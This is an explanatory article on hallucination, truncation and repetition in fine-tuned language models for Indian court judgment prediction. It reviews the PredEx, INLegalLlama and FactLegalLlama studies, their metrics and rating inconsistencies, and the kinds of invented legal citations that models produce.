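# Hallucination, truncation and repetition in fine-tuned language models for legal reasoning, and the case for expert review

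## How a fine-tuned model writes a legal explanation

In judgment prediction with explanation, a model takes the text of a court case, predicts the outcome and writes reasons for it. Researchers have built outcome predictors for courts in China, Brazil, Switzerland, India and elsewhere. Newer systems use large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, and researchers often fine-tune these models by training them further on court judgments or other legal text. The fine-tuned models usually write fluent judicial prose, but three failures recur: they invent or misuse legal sources and facts, stop before the text is complete, or repeat themselves.

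### The task

In *Legal Judgment Reimagined* (2024), Nigam, Sharma and colleagues define the task for the Supreme Court of India. The model receives a document containing the case proceedings and produces a label, 1 if the court accepts the appeal and 0 if it rejects it, followed by an explanation. *NyayaAnumana & INLegalLlama* (2024), by some of the same researchers, adds a third label for appeals that succeed in part.

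The explanation depends heavily on how much of the case the model is given. A full judgment contains the judge's analysis, so even with the final order removed, a model can often infer the result and copy the reasons from that analysis. *TathyaNyaya and FactLegalLlama* (2025) describes a stricter version in which the model gets only the facts, roughly what a judge has before hearing full argument. The model must then supply the law and the reasoning itself, which gives it more opportunity to invent them.

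Smaller models of the BERT family, which classify text rather than generate it, predict the label well but give no reasons. When these Indian projects use a language model to both predict and explain the outcome, they instruct it to give the outcome first and the explanation second. The model generates text in order, so the explanation justifies an outcome already written and cannot have helped to choose it.

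### What the explanation has to contain

A 2007 decision by the Supreme Court of India shows what lawyers expect. Siriguppa Sugars & Chemicals had pledged stocks of sugar to the Central Bank of India as security for a loan. The High Court had directed part of the sale proceeds to unpaid cane growers and workers. The Supreme Court set that order aside and held that the bank could take what it was owed first, and that only a surplus could go to anyone else.

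The court needed authorities to reach its conclusion. An authority is a statute, an earlier decision or another legal source that a writer cites to support a proposition. Here the court used statutory sections on pledges and a precedent, *Bank of Bihar v. State of Bihar*. A precedent is an earlier decision that a later court follows, or has to follow, on the same question of law. The part that counts is the holding, the ruling on a point of law that the earlier court needed to decide the case. A pinpoint citation gives the exact page or paragraph of the relevant passage, so that a reader can check it.

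The court also discussed *State of M.P. v. Jaura Sugar Mills* and read it narrowly. That case had held only that the Cane Commissioner must ensure that growers are paid for their cane. It had not ranked growers ahead of a bank with a pledge. Anyone who cited it for that ranking would be misstating a real case, and the mistake would be hard to spot without opening the case.

This is why one wrong authority can defeat an otherwise sound argument. The argument applies a rule to the facts to reach a result, and the authority gives that rule its legal force. Without it, the court has no legal ground for the result, even though the facts may be right and the logic valid. The damage depends on what other support that step has. In the sugar case, the statute and the precedents supported the same result, so losing one might have changed little. But a reader who finds one invented case has good reason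 to distrust the others too.

The survey *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats authentic and correct legal provisions as a condition for public trust in a judicial assistant. Leading general models have difficulty with legal sources too, not only small fine-tuned ones. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (Juvekar, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) reports that when lawyers graded such models' long answers to an Indian exam for Supreme Court advocates, the handling of authorities and citations was one of three recurring weaknesses.

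### One token at a time

A language model works on tokens, units of text that in English average about three quarters of a word. Given some text, it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software picks one, say "all", adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, where "the" is now the most likely next token at 0.77. The software repeats this step a little over 500 times to write a 400-word explanation.

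The same loop produces a precedent's name, year and paragraph number. Unless someone has attached a search tool, the model cannot look these up. It works only from the text so far and its weights, the billions of numbers set in training.

Decoding is the step that turns the probabilities into one chosen token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, and it is the default in the widely used software library that Hugging Face's *Text generation strategies* documents. The alternative is sampling, a weighted random draw, and the setting called temperature controls how heavily the draw favours the front-runners. The model first gives each token *i* a raw score *z*. Sebastian Raschka, who writes technical guides to language models, gives the formula that turns the scores into probabilities at temperature *T*:

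p_i(T) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose that after "The appeal is" five tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.03 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the probability of the most likely token rises to about 0.73 and that of the least likely falls to about 0.003. At temperature 2, they are about 0.35 and 0.09, but the tokens stay in the same order. Top-k and top-p sampling also remove unlikely tokens before one is chosen. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total.

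A temperature of 0 would mean dividing by zero, so most software treats it as a request for greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step. Two runs may still differ, according to the programming site Real Python, and some current reasoning models don't allow any temperature but the default. The more important limit for legal work is that decoding settings add no knowledge, so even at temperature 0 the model may cite a source that does not exist.

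### How the text ends

Generation can end in two main ways. Hugging Face's *Generation with LLMs* explains that a model should ideally learn when to produce an end token, which marks the answer as complete. If it does not, the software stops at an output limit, a maximum number of new tokens set by the user or the software. The limit applies regardless of content, so it can cut an answer off in the middle of a sentence. The default in that guide is 20 tokens, which has to be raised for a legal explanation.

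The model also has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can handle at once, including both input and output. Nigam and colleagues used a window of 4,096 tokens, but the average case in their collection was about 4,500 tokens long, so a case of that length had to be shortened before the model could start writing.

Current commercial software reports why a model stopped writing. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, a guide for programmers using its Claude models, lists separate codes for ending naturally, reaching the output limit and filling the context window, and it advises treating text from the last two as truncated. The code is not part of the generated text, so a lawyer sees it only if the application shows it.

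### Training and its price

Developers first pretrain a general model to predict the next token across a vast body of text, and its weights come to encode grammar, facts and styles of writing. Continued pretraining applies the same training to raw text from one field. To build INLegalLlama, a model for Indian cases, researchers continued training Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion weights, on 38,321 Supreme Court cases and 100,000 High Court cases. This teaches a model how the text of a judgment tends to continue, but not how to answer a question.

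Supervised fine-tuning, which some of the papers call instruction tuning, trains a model on pairs of an instruction and a desired answer. The second stage of INLegalLlama's training used 12,178 cases, each with its outcome and an explanation. Law students had selected the explanations from the judgments, so the desired answer was the judge's own prose. A model trained this way learns to write like a judge, including citing cases with confidence. If the training examples include the end token, the model also learns where to end an answer.

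Two shortcuts make this affordable:

- Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains small extra matrices beside them, which at INLegalLlama's setting means under 1% as many numbers for a typical 4,096-by-4,096 block of weights.
- 4-bit quantization stores each weight in 4 bits instead of the usual 16, which shrinks a 7-billion-weight model from about 14 gigabytes to about 3.5.

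The researchers report that training INLegalLlama took 48 hours on a single graphics processor and cost about $59. They list using a small 4-bit model as a limitation, as does *TathyaNyaya and FactLegalLlama*, so results from these systems provide little evidence of what a larger model would do with the same data.

None of these stages includes a check that a cited case is real. Training rewards the model for predicting the next token in the training text, and a plausible case name can score nearly as well as a correct one. *Falkor-IRAC* (2026), which proposes such a check for Indian law, criticises earlier Indian systems for predicting or summarising judgments without testing whether their reasoning traces back to actual precedents.

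### Why fine-tune at all

Indian courts have a very large backlog, which is one reason for the demand for legal language models. Hu and colleagues describe judges using them to sort incoming cases and draft documents, lawyers using them for research and contract review, and members of the public using them to understand statutes. Fine-tuning is meant to teach a model the local legal vocabulary and form. *Parameter Efficient Fine Tuning Llama 3.1 for Answering Arabic Legal Questions* (2026) gives this as the reason for training on Jordanian law, since general models are trained on comparatively little Arabic legal text. A small open model can also run on a court's or firm's own machines, so confidential files stay on site.

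The simplest alternative to fine-tuning is prompting, which leaves the weights unchanged. The user describes the task, perhaps with a few worked examples, and the model can draw on this material only while it remains in the context window. In retrieval-augmented generation, software also searches a collection of documents and puts the passages it finds into the prompt. *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (2026) gives the usual argument for retrieval, that knowledge stored in weights is static and sometimes wrong, whereas a reader can look up a retrieved source. *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?* (2026) compares five such set-ups without fine-tuning, two of which use retrieval. A team can also combine retrieval with a fine-tuned model.

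It is now less clear that fine-tuning gives better answers. *WisdomInterrogatory (LuWen)* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning on Chinese legal data gave the best results in predicting statutes and charges, but the commercial model in its comparison was a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5. On Taiwanese judgments, *TW-LegalBench* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general model, led on nearly every measure. Two small Taiwanese models also did well at sentencing, but the researchers suspect that they had memorised judgments from their training data. *Prompting Beats Fine-Tuning* (2026) reached the result in its title on a narrower task, finding sentences that help to explain a statutory term, and its fine-tuned models were of a type that cannot write explanations. On this evidence, cost, control and confidentiality are now stronger reasons than accuracy to fine-tune a small model.

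### The three failures

Suppose a tenant appeals against an eviction, and a model has to explain why the appeal fails. All the examples here are invented.

- A hallucination is a generated statement that is false or that the case file or the cited source does not support: "In *Tarapore Tenants v. Quillon Estates* (1991) this Court held that oral notice is enough", when no such case exists.
- Truncation is the loss of text because a length limit cuts the input or the output: "The appeal must fail, because the landlord served the notice on".
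- A repetition loop is a passage in which the model keeps producing the same or nearly the same words: "The notice was valid. The notice was valid. The notice was valid."

The Tarapore case is a fabricated authority. If it were real but about unpaid rent, it would be a misused authority. A hallucination can also be an invented fact, such as a payment that appears nowhere in the file.

Usage of these terms varies, and *NyayaAnumana & INLegalLlama* classifies looping text as hallucination. Distinguishing the two is useful because a program can find a loop by comparing a text with itself, while finding a false citation requires checking sources outside the text. The failures can still overlap. If a model stuck in a loop never produces its end token, the output limit cuts it off, and the text is both repetitive and truncated.

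Researchers mostly grade an explanation by comparing it with a reference explanation that a human wrote or selected. Overlap metrics, such as ROUGE and BLEU, count the words and phrases that the two texts share. BERTScore measures how similar their tokens are using vectors, lists of numbers that reflect meaning in context, so a paraphrase can still score well. In an expert rating, a legally trained reader scores the explanation on a defined scale. On the scale Nigam and colleagues use, 1 means entirely incorrect or without relevant information, and 5 means completely accurate and possibly better than the expert's own explanation.

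## Indian court models in which all three failures were reported

Nigam and colleagues used this scale to grade models trained on PredEx (short for "prediction with explanation"), a collection of 15,222 annotated Indian judgments. Their main model, Llama 2, is now several generations old, but the study is still worth following closely because it gives both automatic scores and a lawyer's ratings for the same models and prints some of their output. Two later projects by some of the same researchers, INLegalLlama and FactLegalLlama, built on this work.

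### The PredEx data and model

The researchers drew about 20,000 judgments at random from the Supreme Court and the High Courts, using the legal search engine IndianKanoon. Ten law students in their third or fourth year then spent 19 months marking the passages that carried the judge's reasoning, at about 30 judgments a week each. They were to add no reasoning of their own. One student annotated each judgment, and a panel of senior experts settled the doubtful points. After the team removed judgments that were very short or had no clear decision, 12,178 remained for training and 3,044 for testing. Exactly half of the test appeals had succeeded.

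The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 for five passes over the training cases. They paired each case with one of 16 instructions that they had drafted with ChatGPT and legal experts had checked. The team released L-NLProc's *PredEx_Llama-2-7B_Pred-Exp_Instruction-Tuned* on Hugging Face as a 67.1-megabyte adapter, a small file of extra weights that works only with the original Llama 2.

Most judgments were too long for the model, so the team kept only the end of each one. The retained text is described as the last 1,000 words in the methods section, but as the last 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words, in the limitations section. Either way, the model received between a fifth and a third of an average case. The researchers chose the end because earlier work on Indian judgments had got its best predictions from the last 512 tokens, where a judge usually states the conclusion. Their cut therefore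 tends to drop the facts and arguments and keep the court's own reasons.

The researchers limited output to 512 tokens and acknowledge that their fine-tuned models often reached this limit and produced truncated answers.

They compared the fine-tuned model with the base model, the original Llama 2. The base model's prompt contained two worked examples, while the fine-tuned model's prompt had only a short instruction. Any difference in their results could therefore come from the prompts as well as the training.

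### Better automatic scores and a lower rating

Fine-tuning made the explanations look much more like the reference explanations. ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, rose from 0.32 to 0.50 on the PredEx test set. ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, rose from 0.19 to 0.43. BERTScore rose from 0.62 to 0.69.

In the expert rating, by contrast, the base model scored higher than the fine-tuned model, with a mean of 3.06 against 2.84 on a sample of 50 test cases. The fine-tuned model received 18 ratings of 1 or 2, and the base model received 13. Gemini Pro, a commercial model from Google, had the lowest mean, 2.24, although its BERTScore was slightly above the base model's.

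The ratings came from one senior legal expert, who had also mentored the student annotators and advised on the rating scale, and is one of the paper's authors. An author has some reason to hope that the new model does well, so the lower rating for the fine-tuned model is more believable than a higher one would have been. Still, the ratings are one person's opinion of 50 cases, and the total gap of 11 rating points is small enough to be chance. They do rule out an improvement as large as the automatic scores suggest.

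The models also predicted outcomes poorly. When asked for an outcome and an explanation together, the base model got 50.3% of the test cases right and the fine-tuned model 52.2%, compared with 50% for a coin flip. RoBERTa, a BERT-type classifier that gives no reasons, reached 78.2%. Nearly half of the fine-tuned model's answers therefore had the wrong outcome, which made their explanations of little use even when well written.

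When the models had to predict only the outcome, fine-tuning lowered accuracy from 57.3% to about 52%. Nigam and colleagues nevertheless describe a marked improvement in accuracy and depth of explanation in their abstract (*Findings of ACL 2024*). The best support for the accuracy claim comes from a different and much smaller test set.

### Two tables that disagree

That test set contains 54 cases from an older collection, the Indian Legal Documents Corpus (ILDC). Legal experts had written or marked explanations for these cases. The fine-tuned model predicted 31 of the 54 outcomes correctly, and the base model predicted 23. The ratings are harder to interpret because the paper's table of mean ratings conflicts with its table of rating counts.

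| Test set and model | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 3 | Rated 4 | Rated 5 | Mean worked out from the counts | Mean printed in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PredEx, base Llama 2 | 2 | 11 | 22 | 12 | 3 | 3.06 | 3.06 |
| PredEx, fine-tuned Llama 2 | 5 | 13 | 18 | 13 | 1 | 2.84 | 2.84 |
| ILDC, base Llama 2 | 0 | 9 | 22 | 21 | 2 | 3.30 | 3.65 |
| ILDC, fine-tuned Llama 2 | 2 | 3 | 16 | 24 | 9 | 3.65 | 3.30 |

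If the two ILDC means are swapped, they match the counts exactly, so somebody almost certainly switched the model names in one of the tables, though the arithmetic can't show which table. The researchers write that the fine-tuned model did notably well with the expert, which fits the counts, but the remark covers all the ratings, including the PredEx ratings on which that model did worse. *NyayaAnumana & INLegalLlama* (2024), the follow-up paper, reprints the same conflicting means and counts.

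The swap determines which model scored higher overall. If the counts are right, the fine-tuned model averages 3.26 over all 104 rated cases and the base model 3.18. If the printed means are right, the fine-tuned model averages 3.08 and the base model 3.37. The PredEx half is better evidence of whether fine-tuning helped, because the tables agree there, and in that half the expert saw no gain.

Nigam and colleagues go further and write that the fine-tuned model surpasses explanations by legal professionals, citing a rating of 4. Their own scale doesn't support this, because a 4 means that an explanation is comparable to the reference, and only a 5 means that it may be better. In the 50 PredEx cases, the fine-tuned model earned one 5 and the base model earned three. On ILDC, the fine-tuned model earned either nine 5s or two, depending on which table has the names right. Its mean rating on PredEx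 was 2.84, slightly below the 3 given to an explanation that is partly accurate but misses critical details.

### What the two models wrote about the sugar case

The appendix includes both models' answers for the Siriguppa Sugars appeal, in which the Supreme Court put the bank's pledge ahead of the claims of cane growers and workers. The base model predicted that the court would reject the bank's appeal, but the reasons it gave supported the opposite outcome: the bank had priority, the High Court had made an error, and the bank's rights would be upheld.

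A commentary printed beside the answer points out two other errors but doesn't mention the wrong outcome. The base model wrote that a pledge takes precedence over the claims of a "secured" creditor, although the growers and workers were unsecured creditors, as the model itself wrote a few lines later. A secured creditor has a claim on particular property, while an unsecured one has only a claim to be paid. The model also cited paragraphs 15 and 16 of the judgment for statements they do not contain, which is a small-scale misuse of a real source.

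The fine-tuned model predicted the outcome correctly, and its explanation matches the reference explanation almost word for word across two numbered paragraphs, with only trivial differences such as an added comma. A model working from general legal knowledge wouldn't reproduce a judge's text so exactly, so the fine-tuned model either remembered the passage from training or copied it from the input.

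Copying is the much more likely explanation. The fine-tuned answer begins with the paragraph number "18.", which is in the judgment but not at the start of the reference explanation, so the model can't have got it by memorising the reference. The base model, which was not trained on PredEx, also correctly cited paragraph 18 for the finding that the High Court had made an error. The passage comes just before the court's final order, so it is within the last 1,000 words. The researchers also describe the input for this task as including "case proceedings, decisions, and reasoning". That wording may be loose, because a model that could read the decision should have predicted more than 52% of outcomes correctly. But the input very probably did include the reasoning.

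The students had built the references by extracting passages from the judgments, and the fine-tuned model had learned from 12,178 examples to extract similar passages. A high automatic score for overlap with the references therefore shows that the model found the right paragraph, but not that it could work out the bank's priority from the law of pledges. Finding the right paragraph would be little help in a pending case, because no judge has written it yet.

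Copying also explains why the fine-tuned answer has no errors of law, since text copied from a judgment will be accurate as long as the model copies the right part. PredEx presents the pair of answers as evidence that fine-tuning reduces hallucination, and says that the fine-tuned model gave fewer non-factual responses, but it reports no count of such responses for either model. It also does not test how often the fine-tuned model would invent an authority when it had to supply the law itself.

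The commentary on the sugar case praises the fine-tuned model for explaining that the workers would rank equally with secured creditors if the company went into liquidation, but the printed answer doesn't contain this explanation. It only calls the workers unsecured creditors "in the absence of a liquidation". The commentator seems to have supplied the rest from legal knowledge, as a lawyer reading fluent legal text can easily do.

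### What the researchers removed before scoring

Nigam and colleagues found that their models tended to repeat sentences. After generation, they kept the first decision and the first explanation in each output and deleted later repetitions, which they say made the text coherent and concise. They also excluded cases in which a model had produced no output, reasoning that including them could have skewed the results.

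For someone deciding whether to use such a model, however, empty and looping answers are part of its performance. The paper does not report how many outputs repeated themselves, how much text the team deleted or how many cases it dropped. Its automatic scores measure the cleaned output. The expert still noticed some truncated or repetitive answers, so the cleaning missed some.

The rule of keeping the first decision and explanation could hide contradictions like one in an output from Zephyr, another small open model. In a case about a tax assessment that the authorities had revised, Zephyr answered that the court would probably allow the appeal, then that it probably would not, and gave nearly the same reasons both times. Because the appeal had succeeded, this output would count under the rule as a correct prediction with one explanation.

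The dropped cases left a small discrepancy between two of the reported metrics, macro recall and accuracy. Macro recall is the average of the share of successful appeals that a model identifies and the share of failed appeals that it identifies. On a test set with equal numbers of each, it must equal accuracy. The two metrics agree to four decimal places for the BERT-type classifiers but differ for most of the generative models, with the widest gap for Gemini Pro at 51.5% against 50.8%. The simplest explanation is that some cases were missing and the remaining ones were no longer evenly split. The number of missing cases can't be worked out from these small gaps, because dropping equal numbers of successful and failed appeals would leave no gap.

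### INLegalLlama and the looping model

*NyayaAnumana & INLegalLlama* appeared in December 2024. The researchers thought Llama 2 knew too little Indian law, so they continued its pretraining before fine-tuning it. The corpus for this stage held 138,321 judgments, but training ran for only 3,000 steps of 16 texts each, which covered about 48,000 judgments, or roughly a third of one pass.

The researchers also tested the model after continued pretraining alone, before it had seen any example of a finished answer, and this version produced the worst loops. In a labour case about two agreements between a company and a union, it gave no clear decision, and its explanation was "The order is upheld" written eleven times on lines numbered 1.0 to 1.10. In a tax case involving a German corporation, it began with a partnership firm and a Mr D.K. Jain, neither of which is in the reference explanation.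 It then repeated the broken sentence "The firm has no in Germany" until the text stopped after the word "The".

A third output, about a mining lease, has a less obvious loop. The model predicted the outcome correctly and wrote sentences that sound like a judgment, but it kept restating that the High Court should have refused relief. Its paragraph numbers jump from 2 to 12. It omitted the 1934 agreement, on which the case depended, and it too stopped mid-sentence. The researchers remark that this model's output can look good until one compares the explanation with the court's judgment.

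They scored six models on PredEx with seven automatic metrics. The ratings cover the same 50 cases as before. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. METEOR also measures overlap, but counts related word forms as matches. BLANC estimates how much a text helps a language model fill in words missing from the source document, and needs no reference explanation. Aalap is another model that its developers had fine-tuned for Indian legal tasks. The automatic scores in the table are percentages, rounded to one decimal place.

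| Model | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BLEU | METEOR | BERTScore | BLANC | Mean expert rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 31.0 | 24.3 | 25.9 | 8.3 | 18.7 | 63.3 | 17.2 | 2.24 |
| Aalap | 27.1 | 10.0 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 15.3 | 55.4 | 7.4 | 2.46 |
| Llama 2, base | 32.1 | 18.9 | 21.1 | 6.0 | 17.6 | 61.9 | 15.1 | 3.06 |
| Llama 2, fine-tuning only | 49.7 | 43.2 | 44.0 | 25.3 | 36.3 | 69.1 | 28.4 | 2.84 |
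| Llama 2, continued pretraining only | 33.6 | 15.5 | 22.9 | 9.0 | 23.3 | 58.3 | 11.2 | 3.26 |
| INLegalLlama, both stages | 50.8 | 43.4 | 43.8 | 25.6 | 36.4 | 68.3 | 29.3 | 3.54 |

INLegalLlama has the highest rating, 3.54. Its scores on the seven automatic metrics are almost the same as those of the model with fine-tuning only, and slightly lower on BERTScore and ROUGE-L. Yet its rating is 0.70 higher, the largest rating gap between any two versions of Llama 2 in the table.

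Part of the gap may come from the predicted outcomes, since an explanation probably rates better when it supports the correct one. INLegalLlama got 76.1% of outcomes right when it also had to explain them, against 52.2% for the model with fine-tuning only. When INLegalLlama had to give the outcome alone, it got only 52.0% right, so the researchers credit the improvement to chain of thought, in which a model reasons before it answers. But that doesn't fit a set-up in which the outcome comes before the reasons, so it remains unclear why accuracy rose so much.

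The looping model's rating is stranger. Llama 2 with only continued pretraining averaged 3.26, higher than both the base model and the model with only fine-tuning. Of its 50 explanations, 27 received a 3 and 19 a 4. Perhaps loops were rare in the sample, or perhaps the team had already deleted the repeats before the expert saw the text. The paper doesn't report how often loops occurred, so the printed examples show little more than that they did.

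The ILDC results suggest that failed outputs were common for this model. When it had to predict and explain, its reported accuracy was 53.85%, which no whole number of correct answers out of 54 can produce. The other models' results imply that 27 of the 54 appeals succeeded and 27 failed. Given that split, the looping model's precision and recall are possible only if the researchers scored it on at most 39 cases and it predicted the same outcome in all of them. Its accuracy figure therefore leaves out at least 15 of the 54 cases, although all 54 have an expert rating.

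INLegalLlama did not loop in this way, but the researchers report that it sometimes wrote truncated or repetitive text. Their printed sample, from the same mining case, breaks off in the middle of a sentence about who possessed the mines. Before that, it reproduces numbered paragraphs in the style of the judgment, including several that only report what counsel had argued, and then reaches the court's own opinion. Shortly after the point where the sample stops, the reference explanation gives the court's conclusion that, without settling these questions, the High Court was not justified in ordering the state to put the company in possession. The sample therefore lacks the sentence a reader would most need, but the commentary beside it praises its logical organisation and doesn't mention the cut.

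A model can thus average 3.54 even if some of its answers are unfinished. All 50 of INLegalLlama's PredEx explanations received a 3 or a 4, so the expert found none worthless and none better than the reference. Of these, 23 received a 3, the grade for missing critical details. The scale doesn't show which details were missing, or whether the model overlooked them or the software stopped it before it reached them.

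INLegalLlama's mean rating on the ILDC cases was 3.67. The printed table gives the model with fine-tuning only a mean of 3.30, but its rating counts give 3.65. If the counts are right, INLegalLlama led by a total of one rating point across 54 cases. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model with no training on these cases, was rated 3.60, a figure the researchers converted from another scale. The benefit of the extra training stage is therefore clear on the PredEx sample but uncertain on ILDC.

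### FactLegalLlama and the missing ratings

In all of this work, the models could read at least part of the judge's reasoning. *TathyaNyaya and FactLegalLlama* (2025) removed it and fine-tuned a newer model, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, on the facts of each case alone. Law students marked the factual passages in the main collection. A second collection used passages that IndianKanoon's software had labelled as facts, and the researchers warn that those labels are not entirely reliable.

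FactLegalLlama had no judicial reasoning to copy, and its explanations overlapped far less with the reference explanations. Its best version had a ROUGE-2 score of 0.11, against 0.43 for INLegalLlama. The comparison is rough because the models, cases and inputs all differ, but a gap this large would be expected if the earlier models' scores came mostly from copying.

Fine-tuning helped on the main collection, where ROUGE-1 rose from 0.28 to 0.34 and BERTScore from 0.53 to 0.58. It mostly hurt on the machine-labelled collection, where ROUGE-1 was 0.19 before fine-tuning, 0.17 after fine-tuning on the larger version of that collection, and 0.12 after fine-tuning on the smaller one. The paper's general claim that fine-tuning substantially improves the explanations therefore holds only for the human-annotated data. Outcome prediction stayed weak, at 54% on the main test set, compared with about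 61% for the classifier XLNet.

The abstract of *TathyaNyaya and FactLegalLlama* describes the task as producing grounded explanations from facts alone. The results table contains only automatic scores, which cannot establish whether the explanations were sound, and none of them tests whether a cited section or precedent exists. The paper mentions an evaluation on a smaller subset of cases but reports no ratings from it. It lists the lack of extensive expert evaluation as a limitation and acknowledges that hallucination remains unresolved. The missing ratings matter because the risk of invented law is greatest when a model sees only the facts.

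In 2024, Nigam and colleagues had planned a different remedy, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgments of a model's outputs to train it further. *ReGal* (2025) has since tried PPO, a reinforcement-learning method, on Indian judgment prediction and summarization. With any such method, the model learns to produce whatever is rewarded, so rewarding overlap with a judge's text would encourage more copying.

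## Invented and misused legal authorities

When a model has to supply the law itself, as FactLegalLlama does, it can go wrong in more ways than by inventing a case.

### Kinds of error

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, identified more than 1,000 court filings with invented citations, some of which led to sanctions. The first four examples below come from American filings described in that paper, and the others come from tests of language models.

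- The case does not exist. A litigant without a lawyer cited *Graham v. Nyquist* (1974) to a federal court in Nevada, but there is no such case.
- The name and the reference belong to different cases. A lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.* with a database number that leads to *Dolberry v. Jakob*.
- The quotation is not in the source. A plaintiff in Colorado quoted *Chambers v. NASCO*, a real decision of the US Supreme Court, for words that do not appear in it.
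- The case is real but does not support the claim. A brief cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for the rule that a plaintiff must show the precise content of a defamatory statement. The decision does not deal with that point.
- The provision, page or paragraph is wrong. In an example from Hu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering*, a user asks whether a wife's concealed illness is a ground for annulling a marriage in China. GPT-4o mini cited Article 1049 of the Civil Code, but the rule is in Article 1053.
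- The law was not in force at the time. In 2014 the Supreme Court of Thailand held that a woman could not inherit her sister's social security payment. An amendment of 2015 added siblings to the list of heirs. Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026), in *NitiBench+*, show a model that read the amended section and wrongly decided the 2014 case in her favour.
- The statement contradicts the case file. A model in *ReGal* wrote that the court had upheld the appellant's right to privacy under Article 21 of the Indian constitution. The judgment contained no such reasoning.

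A model can report the opposite of what a court held. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, found that an AI research tool from Westlaw, a large legal database, cited *Robers v. United States* for the view that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has recovered part of the money. The Supreme Court had held the opposite. The researchers consider such errors potentially more dangerous than an invented case, because the link leads to a real decision and only someone who reads it will notice the mistake.

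The same tool sometimes attributed a party's arguments or actions to the court. This is a risk for models trained on judgments, because a judgment sets out both sides' arguments at length before giving the court's view.

Researchers define hallucination differently, so their rates are hard to compare. Magesh and colleagues count an answer as hallucinated if it is false, or if it is true but cites a source that does not support it. By this definition, a correct statement that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage is a hallucination if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. They call the same statement incomplete if it cites nothing. When Liu and colleagues measure error rates in models, they count only nonexistent cases and mismatched names, so their figures are a lower bound on the hallucination rate. In *Gaps or Hallucinations?* (2024), Hou, Jurayj and colleagues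 use a much broader definition that includes repetition, an informal style and the omission of a case that the text should have cited.

### Why models produce them

Legal citations have a rigid form, with two party names separated by "v.", then a year, a volume, a court and a page. That form appears in almost every judgment a model trains on, but any one precedent may appear only a few times or never. After "*Tarapore Tenants v.*", the model can therefore predict that another party name should follow, then a date and a page number, but it has little evidence about which name, date or number is right. It still picks a token at every step, so the likely result is a correctly formatted citation with the wrong content.

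One of the citations that Liu and colleagues collected from ChatGPT models shows how convincing this can be: "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993)". It names a series of reports, a volume, a page range, a court and a year, all in the correct order. The reference does lead to a real case, but that case is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

Models are less likely to get details wrong about famous cases. Magesh and colleagues give the example of a model recalling the year of *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school segregation case, which a great many documents mention. The training data may contain almost nothing about an obscure case, so the model may produce a realistic but wrong year.

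A model could decline to cite anything, but common ways of grading discourage this. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct citation and nothing for either a wrong one or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, and declining earns zero, so guessing always pays. Now suppose a wrong citation costs *k* points. If *p* is the chance of being right, a guess pays only when

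p − k(1 − p) > 0, or p > k / (1 + k)

If a wrong citation loses one point, the model should cite only when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and a three-point penalty raises that threshold to 75%. An invented case can harm a lawyer far more than a gap in the argument, so a legal test without a penalty wrongly rewards guessing. Fine-tuning on judgments also encourages guessing, because judges hardly ever write that they cannot remember a precedent. The training answers therefore contain almost no examples of admitting ignorance.

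Chen (2026), in *LegalCiteBench*, tested 21 models on American case law without access to sources. On the tasks that required recalling authorities, 20 of the 21 had a misleading answer rate above 94%, which measures how often a model gives a specific authority that is wrong or barely overlaps with the right answer. Newer training methods may not help. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, cite research by Kirichenko and colleagues in which fine-tuning for reasoning made models on average 24% worse at declining to answer.

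The Indian models write the outcome before the reasons, which probably adds to the problem. When that outcome is wrong, there may be no real authority to support it, so the model can justify it only by misusing a source or inventing one.

### What further training does

Fine-tuning could plausibly make invention worse. The judgments in a training set cite many precedents that a small model has never learned, and training rewards the model for producing their names anyway. The model may learn some of these names, but it may also learn to write a specific name whether or not it can recall one. A precedent that appears only once or twice in the training set is hard to memorise but still reinforces this habit. PredEx doesn't count invented authorities, so it can't show whether this happened.

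Training can also reduce how often models invent legal authorities, at least for statutes. Hu, Gan and colleagues built LegalHalBench, a set of 1,988 questions covering more than 800 provisions of Chinese civil and criminal law. The civil questions came mainly from enquiries to a law firm, and the criminal ones from court judgments. The team then trained two small open models in two stages.

The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on 16,032 question-and-answer pairs. For most pairs, GPT-4 Turbo drafted an answer, and software extracted the statutes cited in it and found the closest real provision for each in a database. GPT-4 Turbo then revised the answer to match the real text. For the other 3,883 pairs, the researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo a real provision and had it write a question and answer about it.

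The second stage was preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers to the same question. The better answer was the corrected one from the first stage, and the worse answer was the model's own latest attempt. The team ran three rounds. After each round, they dropped the questions that the model now answered well and without a false statute, leaving the harder ones for the next.

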